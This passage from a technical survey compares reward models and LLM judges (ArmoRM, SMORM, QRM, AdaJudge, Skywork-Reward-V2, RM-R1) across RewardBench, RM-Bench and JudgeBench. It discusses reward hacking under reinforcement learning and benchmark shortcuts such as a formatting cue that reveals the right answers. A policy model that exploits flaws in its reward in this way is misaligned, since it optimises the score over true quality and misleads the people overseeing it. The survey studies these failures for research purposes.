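| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 59.8 | 67.1 |

ArmoRM beats the small Skywork model by 5.2 points on RewardBench but trails it by almost 8 points on each of the other tests. The results weaken the case for ArmoRM as a cheap substitute for GPT-4, at least when correctness matters. GPT-4o leads ArmoRM by 6.5 points on PPE correctness. The two look equal on JudgeBench, but GPT-4o was scored by a stricter standard.

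### Two different scoring rules

An LLM judge usually sees both responses at once and may favour whichever comes first. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each LLM judge twice on each pair, reversing the order the second time. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order makes no difference and one correct comparison is enough.

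As a result, chance is not the same for the two kinds of scorer:

| Scorer | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Reward model with random scores | 50% |
| Judge that tosses a coin each time | 25% |
| Judge that picks randomly among win, loss and tie | 33% |
| Judge that always picks the first response | 0% |
| Judge that always follows the same irrelevant feature | 50% |

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt. That prompt didn't allow ties, so coin tosses would have earned about 25%. Tan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4o did no better than chance, because they treat 50% as random guessing for judges too.

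The stricter rule can create a gap where none exists. Skywork, for example, released both a reward model and a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scored 62.3% and the judge 53.4%. The judge never declared a tie, but it reversed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order changed. In each of those pairs one of its two verdicts was right, so its accuracy on single verdicts was

$$53.4 + \frac{18.9}{2} \approx 62.9\%$$

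That is slightly higher than the reward model's score. Tan and colleagues' finding that reward models perform about as well as much more powerful LLMs therefore depends considerably on the scoring rule.

Qian and colleagues report both kinds of score for several judges. Skywork's 70B judge was right on 65.8% of the 620 pairs by the usual measure, ten points above ArmoRM. When they required it to be right in both orders, its score fell to 54.7%, a point below ArmoRM's.

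### What written reasoning adds

The best judges on JudgeBench are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their advantage is probably larger than it looks, because they had to pick the right response with the pair shown in both orders. All the judges below used the same prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before analysing the two responses. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons.

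| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

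At high effort, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, while four of the reward models each got 21 right. The coding set is too small to rank the reward models, but o3-mini's lead over those four is very unlikely to be chance. More effort also helped a great deal on logic puzzles and much less on knowledge questions. This makes sense if many of those questions depend on a fact that the judge either knows or doesn't.

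The o3-mini settings vary the amount of reasoning but always include some. The F/S-RM model, which Wu and colleagues trained to answer either immediately or after reasoning, allows a more direct test. These are the 8B version's results over 700 verdicts, evidently the 350 pairs in both orders. Each verdict seems to count separately, so chance is 50%.

| Mode | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
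|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 62.6 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Reasons first | 61.9 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 72.4 |

Again, reasoning helped most on logic puzzles and coding and not at all on knowledge. Across the 700 verdicts, turning reasoning on corrected 180 but made 127 correct ones wrong. Letting the model choose when to reason raised its score slightly, to 73.0%.

Qian and colleagues' JudgePanel, a 14B judge that writes out a discussion among several imagined evaluators, was right on 74.5% of the 620 pairs, or 68.0% when it had to be right in both orders. Further training on a few hundred examples from related datasets raised the first figure to 77.9%. Both of these 2026 judges are small, so their results don't show how well the largest models of 2026 can judge. They also can't be ranked against o3-mini, because the scoring rules or the pairs differ.

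Single-score models have also improved. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model scored 73.4% in July 2025 without writing any reasoning, about the same as F/S-RM scored when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Judging and solving

Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, since the judge only has to choose between two candidates. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions, then comparing their accuracy as solvers and as judges.

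| Model | Overall: solver | Judge | Mathematics: solver | Judge | Coding: solver | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, each model's two scores are close, and Claude scores highest on both tasks. But the comparison covers only four models, and the prompt partly creates the link between the scores by telling the judge to answer the question itself first. The judge can then pick the response that agrees with its own answer.

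A rough calculation for the knowledge questions shows how far this would get it. Claude solved 61.0% of them. Suppose it judged by picking the response that matched its own answer whenever that answer was right, and otherwise tossed a coin. If the same attempt served for both orders, it would score

$$0.610 + 0.390 \times 0.25 \approx 71\%$$

If it made a fresh, independent attempt each time, it would score

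$$(0.610 + 0.390 \times 0.5)^2 \approx 65\%$$

Claude scored 62.3%, a little below both. The same method predicts 55% to 62% for GPT-4o, which scored only 50.7%. GPT-4o wrote the wrong responses, so when it repeats one of its mistakes, it will favour the wrong response instead of guessing.

Mathematics and coding depart from the pattern in opposite directions. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because logical errors in mathematics are generally easier to spot. A judge can sometimes reject an answer without solving the problem, for instance by substituting the answer into the original equation.

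On coding, all four models were much better at solving problems than at judging answers. This is probably because a judge can't compare programs the way it compares final answers, since two correct programs may look quite different and a faulty one may look almost the same as a correct one. Even after writing a working program itself, the judge has to trace how the two programs it is judging behave on unusual inputs.

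An ordinary reward model doesn't write its own solution to compare with the responses, which may help explain why the 2024 models did so poorly on coding.

### Why ArmoRM's RewardBench score misled

ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning category but about 60% on JudgeBench and PPE correctness. The later tests are harder, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest seems to come from the mathematics pairs in RewardBench's PRM Math subset.

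Lambert and colleagues report separate results for this subset. The code figures below follow from the other two rows, because mathematics and code count equally.

| RewardBench test | Backbone's own reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| PRM Math | 77.9 | 98.7 |
| Code, average of six languages | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| Reasoning category | 86.4 | 97.3 |

Nearly all the gain came from mathematics, where errors fell from 99 to 6 out of 447. The backbone's own reward model was already very good at the code pairs, and ArmoRM's heads and gate added only about a point.

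Both scorers use the same frozen features, but ArmoRM's gate was also trained on 80,000 pairs from PRM800K, the dataset that supplied the subset's wrong answers. Developers often train reward models on PRM800K, and Tan and colleagues suspect that this kind of overlap explains why top models score up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning tests.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that every right answer in the subset puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A scorer could get all 447 pairs right by checking for the box.

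A test of whether reward models used this cue swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A scorer that looked only at the format would have fallen to 0%, so the models were also responding to something else, which could still have been the difference in style between human and machine writing.

ArmoRM's gain was concentrated in a subset with a perfect formatting cue, and its training included material from the same source. Either may have caused the gain, but that is an inference. Wang and colleagues didn't test the model without the 80,000 pairs or describe their format. It is also unclear whether ArmoRM was among the models tested with swapped formats.

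Another result supports the inference. The fixed-weight version of ArmoRM scored 92.5% on Reasoning. If its code score was also about 95%, its PRM Math score was about 90%, so choosing just 19 weights removed more than half of the errors. A simple, consistent cue would make that easy, but features that encode correctness well could too.

The second result counts against that alternative. ArmoRM did worse than the backbone's own reward model on the mathematics pairs that Liu and colleagues built for RM-Bench. If it had found a better way to read correctness from the features, it should have improved on those pairs too.

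## Joint training, more data and new gates, 2025 to 2026

ArmoRM's developers froze its backbone and trained only the heads and the gate, so the backbone learned nothing from the attribute ratings. Later researchers tried training the backbone on ratings and comparisons together, predicting a range of scores instead of one, and changing which parts of a response each head uses. Others kept the ordinary single-score design and collected better comparisons. On mathematics and code, better comparisons and stronger backbones generally raised accuracy more than the new designs did.

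### SMORM: two kinds of label, one backbone

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), which learns from both comparisons between responses and human ratings on several attributes. Comparisons are plentiful, but careful ratings are expensive, and HelpSteer2 has only about 20,000 rated responses.

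One backbone produces the features $f(x,y)$, and two linear heads read them. The first returns an overall score $r_s$, and the second returns $K$ attribute scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_s(x,y_c)-r_s(x,y_r))}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-a_k\big)^2\right]$$

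Here $a_k$ is the annotator's rating on attribute $k$. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second is the squared error that NVIDIA used. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses. Both terms adjust the backbone, so the overall head can use features learned from ratings, and the attribute heads can use features learned from comparisons.

A developer can then score responses with the overall head alone (SMORM-F), with the average of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or with the average of both heads' outputs (SMORM-M). Each option takes one pass through the backbone.

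### A floor under the attribute average

Zhang and colleagues prove a relation between the overall score and the attribute average, $r_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k$. The theorem assumes that both heads have reached their best possible weights, and that three conditions hold:

- The features have bounded length: $\|f(x,y)\| \le B$ for every prompt and response.
- The features vary in every direction. Formally, the matrices $\Sigma_S = \mathbb{E}[(f_c - f_r)(f_c - f_r)^\top]$ and $\Sigma_M = \mathbb{E}[f_m f_m^\top]$ are positive definite, where $f_c$, $f_r$ and $f_m$ are the features of chosen, rejected and rated responses.
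- Attribute scores and preferences point the same way overall. With $\mu_S = \mathbb{E}[f_c - f_r]$, $C_M = \mathbb{E}[f_m \mathbf{a}^\top]$ and $\alpha = \mu_S^\top \Sigma_M^{-1} C_M$, the entries of $\alpha$ have a non-negative sum.

The last condition is simpler than it looks. Each entry of $\alpha$ is the average amount by which one attribute head scores chosen responses above rejected ones. The condition therefore requires only that chosen responses do at least as well as rejected ones on the attributes in total. Under these conditions, there are constants $c \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon \ge 0$ such that every response satisfies

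$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k}{K\,\mu_S^\top \Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S}$$

The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, which gives both heads exact solutions. It then splits the attribute heads' weights into a part aligned with the overall head and a remainder. The aligned part contributes $c\,r_s$, and $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the remainder can add or subtract.

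A higher overall score therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the attribute average, but the average itself can still be lower. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Response A has an overall score of 4, so its attribute average is at least 1. Response B has an overall score of 3, so its average is at least 0.5. The averages could still be 1.2 for A and 2.0 for B. The same argument gives a maximum of $c\,r_s + \varepsilon$, so the response with the higher overall score is guaranteed to have the higher attribute average only when the overall scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon/c$, which is 4 points here.

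The theorem is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the features are bounded and a large enough $\varepsilon$ always makes the inequality true. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$ for a real model. The proof also treats the features as fixed, so it would apply equally to two heads on a frozen backbone and cannot explain why training the backbone jointly helps.

The average is also the wrong quantity to preserve when judging reasoning, because a response that scores 1 for correctness and 3.5 on each of HelpSteer2's other four attributes still averages 3.

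According to a second theorem, joint training with enough data gives both heads a lower expected error than training each alone. The argument is that comparisons and ratings both carry information about the same backbone parameters, so using both leaves less uncertainty about them. This assumes that one set of parameters can fit both kinds of label. The balance between the losses also matters in practice. When the researchers gave the ratings ten times their normal weight, the overall head did slightly worse than an ordinary single-score model.

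### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar prompts

Reward models usually have to score prompts unlike those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by training reward models on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons and on HelpSteer2 ratings, then using them on prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback. The reward models and the policy started from Google's Gemma 2B.

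The reinforcement learning runs used 20,000 prompts. The best-of-N test used 1,000, with N rising from 1 to 405. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, provided the gold score, which stood in for true quality. If reward hacking occurred, the score from the reward model being tested would rise while the gold score fell.

Two earlier remedies gave mixed results. GRM, a single-score model that keeps some of its backbone's text-generation training, raised the gold score in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-N sampling as N grew. ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, lowered the gold score in reinforcement learning and raised it modestly in best-of-N.

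The researchers also trained an overall model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. This combination beat GRM and ODIN in both tests, but in best-of-N it did worse than the overall model alone because the weak attribute model added errors to the combined score. Adding criteria to a reward, even sensible ones, can therefore make selection worse.

SMORM avoided this problem and had the highest gold scores in both tests. SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, although it does not use the attribute scores to rank responses. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training the backbone on ratings, not from combining several scores at the end.

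The gold score comes from another learned reward model, so it may share biases with the models under test. The reinforcement learning runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking more likely than in normal practice. With the larger Mistral 7B backbone, neither GRM nor the ordinary single-score model showed clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better.

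In another test, GPT-4o compared policies' responses to 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. This time, the reward models had been trained on comparisons from the same collection. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with SMORM-F in 75.7% of cases and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 23.8%. Its instructions listed level of detail among the qualities to consider, so longer answers may have had an advantage.

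### SMORM's benchmark gains are smaller on reasoning

The next table compares SMORM-L with attribute models trained only on ratings. SMORM-L was also trained on comparisons, 40,000 for the HelpSteer2 rows and 400,000 for the UltraFeedback rows.

| Backbone and ratings | RewardBench: ratings only | SMORM-L | Reasoning category: ratings only | SMORM-L | RM-Bench: ratings only | SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
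| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 42.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

With Mistral and HelpSteer2, the RewardBench average rose 13.9 points, but the Reasoning score rose only 1.7. Most of the gain came from Safety, which rose from 54.3 to 83.6, and Chat, from 71.8 to 94.4. The Gemma models gained more on Reasoning, but only went from below chance to slightly above it.

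Some of the improvement must come from the extra comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also trained SMORM without new annotations, by converting the existing ratings into comparisons. With a Llama 3.2 3B backbone, the RewardBench average still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on UltraFeedback. Joint training therefore helps even without extra annotations, although these models remained close to chance.

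The overall head improved too. With Mistral and the larger dataset, SMORM-F scored 80.1 on Reasoning, compared with 69.5 for an ordinary single-score model. But in three of the four combinations of backbone and data, a simpler method scored higher on Reasoning. With Mistral and the smaller dataset, for example, SMORM-F scored 74.7, while label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, scored 79.7.

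A larger SMORM-L, with 8 billion parameters and a gate like ArmoRM's, matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4 using about 100,000 training examples instead of 1.6 million. It scored higher than ArmoRM on Chat Hard (85.1 against 76.8) but lower on Reasoning (91.3 against 97.3). The Reasoning gap is hard to interpret because ArmoRM had probably learned cues specific to that category.

One measurement bears directly on whether a correctness head detects errors. Zhang and colleagues computed how much higher each attribute head scored right answers than wrong ones on RM-Bench. These are the average gaps, on a normalized scale, for pairs whose answers have the same style:

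| Attribute | Ratings only: average gap | Variance | SMORM: average gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 1.55 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 1.29 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The correctness head trained only on ratings gave right and wrong answers the same score on average. After joint training, right answers scored 0.43 higher on average. If the score gaps between right and wrong answers follow a bell curve, joint training raised the share of pairs in which the head ranked the right answer first from half to about 70%. The complexity and verbosity scores also varied much less within pairs, so they had less effect on the total score.

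These figures combine all four RM-Bench domains, so easy safety pairs may account for part of the improvement. The comparisons improved the correctness head, but the average gaps for correctness and helpfulness were identical after joint training, which suggests that the two heads still measure much the same thing.

### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary regression head may be unable to tell solutions that deserve 4 for correctness from equally common ones that deserve 0. It then gives them all 2, the same score as a reliably mediocre answer. URM and QRM are designed to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from reliable mediocrity.

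*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) introduced URM, which predicts a mean and a spread for each attribute. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which has a similar design, distinguishes uncertainty caused by inconsistent labels from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. A single URM's spread mainly captures inconsistent labels. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the 2024 paper used a group of URMs and measured how much they disagreed. Predictions with low uncertainty were more reliable, so a developer could send uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

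Modelling uncertainty may have added little to URM's accuracy. When URM's developers started from a Skywork reward model already trained on HelpSteer2, a version with single predictions did not improve on it, and neither did one of the two versions with uncertainty. When they started from FsfairX, the model behind ArmoRM's backbone, which had not been trained on HelpSteer2, every version improved substantially, including the one with single predictions. Much of that gain evidently came from the HelpSteer2 ratings.

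QRM, from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), predicts several points of each attribute's distribution, called quantiles. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the level that 10% of ratings fall below. For a quantile $\tau$ and an error $u$, equal to the rating minus the prediction, the standard loss is

$$\ell_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (\tau - 1)u & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

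At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 for a prediction one point too low and 0.9 for a prediction one point too high. Training therefore lowers the prediction until about a tenth of ratings lie below it. A gating network then combines the attribute distributions into one reward distribution.

If a developer ranks responses by the mean of that distribution, the score is again a weighted sum of the attributes' means. The extra information matters when the developer uses another part of the distribution, such as a low quantile. The solution that might deserve 0 or 4 has a 10% quantile of 0, while the reliably mediocre answer has one of 2, so a cautious developer would rank the mediocre answer higher. QRM's developer, Nicolai Dorka, trained a policy in this risk-averse way and found that it produced fewer extremely poor responses. But if the model can't distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one,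 it gives both the same distribution, and they score the same whichever quantile the developer uses.

QRM and URM did well on the first RewardBench. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the 27-billion-parameter QRM ranked third on the leaderboard, URM thirteenth and ArmoRM twenty-fourth. A single-score Skywork model of the same size as QRM ranked fourth.

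*Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or very similar training data. It also compared several 27B models from this family on other benchmarks, and Skywork's original single-score model had the best average, ahead of every version with a modified loss. Skywork was comparing its own model with variants of it, and the team cautions that the finding may not extend to other families.

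Redesigns of this kind have continued to bring small gains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 on the first RewardBench, half a point above Skywork's 8B model. On Reasoning, the two models differed by 0.2 points.

### AdaJudge: a gate that also reads the response

The features at the last token may barely reflect a wrong sign in the middle of a proof. AdaJudge, which Miao and colleagues released in January 2026, therefore combines the last-token and mean readings with an attention reading. The attention reading gives each token a learned weight, so a few tokens can dominate the result.

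A small network turns each reading $z$ into a score $s$, and a gate mixes the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \pi_L s_L + \pi_M s_M + \pi_A s_A, \qquad \pi_L + \pi_M + \pi_A = 1$$

The subscripts stand for last-token, mean and attention. All three are views of overall quality, not separate criteria such as correctness and safety. Miao and colleagues leave multi-objective scoring to future work. AdaJudge also adds two or three small transformer blocks on top of the backbone to refine the features before the readings.

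ArmoRM's gate depends only on the prompt, but AdaJudge's gate depends on both the prompt and the response. Two responses to one prompt can therefore get different weights, which removes ArmoRM's limit. In a simplified example with two readings, response A scores 1.0 and 3.0 and response B scores 1.2 and 3.2. B scores higher on both, so any shared weights would rank B first. If the gate puts 90% of its weight on the second reading for A but only 50% for B, the totals are 2.8 and 2.2, and A ranks first. This could help the model respond to a decisive error, but it could also let a response gain from features unrelated to quality.

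The controlled comparison used the same backbones and training data for each method:

| Backbone and method | RM-Bench overall | Mathematics | Code | Hard pairs | JudgeBench overall | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 67.3 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mean | 67.3 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 63.4 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 71.1 | 68.0 | 61.9 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
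| Qwen3-4B, last token | 67.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 35.0 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean | 69.4 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdaJudge | 70.8 | 68.9 | 61.6 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 58.2 | 81.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge scored 3.8 points higher on RM-Bench than last-token reading. Safety rose 7.6 points, chat 3.9, code 2.4 and mathematics 1.4, so three quarters of the gain came from safety and chat. On JudgeBench, AdaJudge judged about nine more of the 350 pairs correctly than mean reading did.

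The results on Qwen3-4B were uneven. RM-Bench mathematics improved by about eight points, but code fell by about six. JudgeBench's reasoning category fell from 65.3% with mean reading to 58.2%. This drop of seven correct pairs out of 98 could be chance, but it does not support the idea that a more flexible reading helps with logic.

With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, AdaJudge raised the RM-Bench average from 58.0 to 59.8 but made style bias worse. Accuracy on easy pairs rose from 79.1% to 92.2%, while accuracy on hard pairs fell from 34.7% to 21.1%.

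Removing the extra blocks from the Qwen3-4B version lowered its JudgeBench score from 66.0% to 62.6%, about the level of ordinary last-token reading. Keeping the blocks but using only the attention reading gave 65.1%. The extra blocks therefore seem to matter more on JudgeBench than the gate does.

### Better comparisons for an ordinary model

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recruited specialist annotators and collected 40,476 comparisons. Science and mathematics annotators needed a relevant degree, and those comparing programs needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from much worse to much better.

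The researchers then trained single-score models on this and older datasets, always starting from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Differences in this table therefore come mainly from the data:

| Training comparisons | RM-Bench overall | Mathematics | Code | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 66.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
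| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics only | 78.4 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 73.5 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, all English subsets | 79.9 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 73.7 |

The English subsets raised mathematics accuracy by 10.4 points over HelpSteer2-Preference, the best older dataset. Relevant judgements from qualified people mattered more than the number of comparisons, since the science and mathematics subset gave a gain of 5.8 points with only 4,918 comparisons, about half as many as HelpSteer2-Preference.

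The model trained only on code scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code pairs and 54.8% on JudgeBench's, lower on both than the model trained only on science and mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that their annotation guidelines are responsible, because annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as whether a program worked, while the benchmarks test only whether it works.

Trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model scored 67.3% on RM-Bench, and AdaJudge raised this to 71.1%. The ordinary 70B model trained on all the HelpSteer3 subsets scored 78.5%. The comparison is rough because the backbones come from different families and the training procedures differed, but the stronger backbone appears to have helped more than the new gate.

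*Skywork-Reward-V2* focuses on checking labels. Human annotators verified a core set of comparisons, using search engines to check facts and a language model that ran code to check programs. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-verified examples. This process prioritised pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Later, reward models and language models filtered or relabelled tens of millions of existing comparisons.

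Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the early training data produced no improvement over the starting model. Filtering with language models but without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points.

In a separate test of human annotation, the starting reward model averaged 71.0. Training it on labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Labels from people who checked the responses using the full procedure, including search and code execution, raised it to 74.2.

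The resulting Llama 3.1 8B model, which writes no reasoning, scored 89.3% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs, slightly more than the reasoning model o3-mini at high effort. It also led o3-mini by 9 points on knowledge, but trailed it by 14 points on logic puzzles and 21 on coding.

### RewardBench 2: choosing one response in four

RewardBench 2 lets researchers compare the new designs with the data-driven models on less familiar material. Malik and colleagues built it mostly from previously unreleased prompts that people had written to chatbots. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, where several answers are equally right.

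Except for ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing would pick the correct one 25% of the time. The 183 mathematics prompts range from school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. The researchers used majority voting among model answers to find responses that were likely correct or incorrect, then checked every item by hand.

RewardBench 2 scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven other tests, and the quality of the models' selections correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The mathematics scores were especially good predictors of performance in mathematics and programming.

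RewardBench 2 is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Among reward models well matched to the policy, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Some models with higher scores produced much worse policies, because they came from a different line of base models than the policy or were trained on different prompts. A developer who picks the top scorer may therefore get a poor policy.

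These results come from Malik and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

| Scorer | Output | Overall | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | One score | 73.1 | 62.8 |
| URM, 8B | Mean and spread per attribute | 73.9 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 2024 | One score | 75.8 | 70.5 |
| QRM, 27B | Distribution per attribute | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | One score | 61.3 | 71.6 |
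| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | One score | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | One score | 86.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written judgement | 79.5 | 89.8 |

The two Skywork-Reward-V2 8B models had the highest overall scores in these 2025 results, which predate the general models released in 2026.

URM got about two more mathematics prompts right than the 2024 Skywork model of the same size, and QRM got about one fewer than its 27B counterpart. With 183 prompts, the standard error is more than three points, so these differences are negligible. Replacing the 2024 Skywork data with the curated 2025 data raised the score of a single-score Llama 3.1 8B model by 14.8 points.

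The backbone also matters. Skywork's Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 71.6% on mathematics, while its Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion scored 59.6% after training on the same curated data. In controlled experiments, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat Llama-based models ten times their size. They found no clear effect of training data on mathematics, but they compared only two datasets and the two combined, and neither dataset had been through Skywork's later checks.

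Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 points below the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 8B model overall but 12.2 points above it on mathematics. Some of that lead may come from the test format. Malik and colleagues tested language-model judges with all four responses shown together and with one shown at a time, and reported whichever worked better, while an ordinary reward model scores each response alone. Gemini can also work through the problem before it chooses.

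## Judges that reason before they score, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led JudgeBench by working through each problem before choosing an answer. A reward model with a scoring head cannot do this because it makes only one pass through the backbone, where every token goes through the same number of layers however difficult the problem is.

A generative judge writes text before its verdict. Each token takes another pass through the network, and each pass can use what the judge has already written. A judge could solve the equation from the first section line by line and compare its result with the two answers. It can also write a few lines about an easy pair and several pages about a hard one.

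For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, the judge writes a text $j$ of $T$ tokens with probability

$$p(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_1, \dots, j_{t-1})$$

The judge gives its verdict at the end of its text. It usually samples that text at random, so it may reach different verdicts on the same pair of responses. Many such judges also choose between responses instead of scoring them. Picking the best of 16 responses then takes at least 15 written comparisons, while a reward model needs only one pass per response.

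Combining several sampled judgements can reduce random errors. Generative Verifiers (2024) takes a majority vote over written assessments. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes principles for judging the responses, critiques the responses against those principles and combines the results of several samples. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five samples is right 84% of the time, but voting does not correct an error that every sample repeats, such as the same misreading of the problem.

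Writing critiques was not enough to make DeepSeek-GRM good at judging mathematics. Wu and colleagues, who built F/S-RM, list the 27B version of DeepSeek-GRM at 59.2% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, about the same as Nemotron, and at 68.0% on code, well above Nemotron. Qian and colleagues measured DeepSeek-GRM at 56.5% on the 620 JudgeBench pairs, less than a point above ArmoRM.

### How RM-R1 judges a pair

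RM-R1, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2025, first classifies each prompt as reasoning or chat. Reasoning includes mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat includes open-ended conversation, style and safety.

For a reasoning prompt, RM-R1 solves the problem itself, then uses its solution as a reference to compare the two responses for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight, justifies the weights and compares the responses.

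Like ArmoRM's gate, RM-R1 sets weights for each prompt, but it also chooses the criteria. Its verdict isn't calculated from those weights, so RM-R1 could give accuracy a weight of 40% and still choose the friendlier response.

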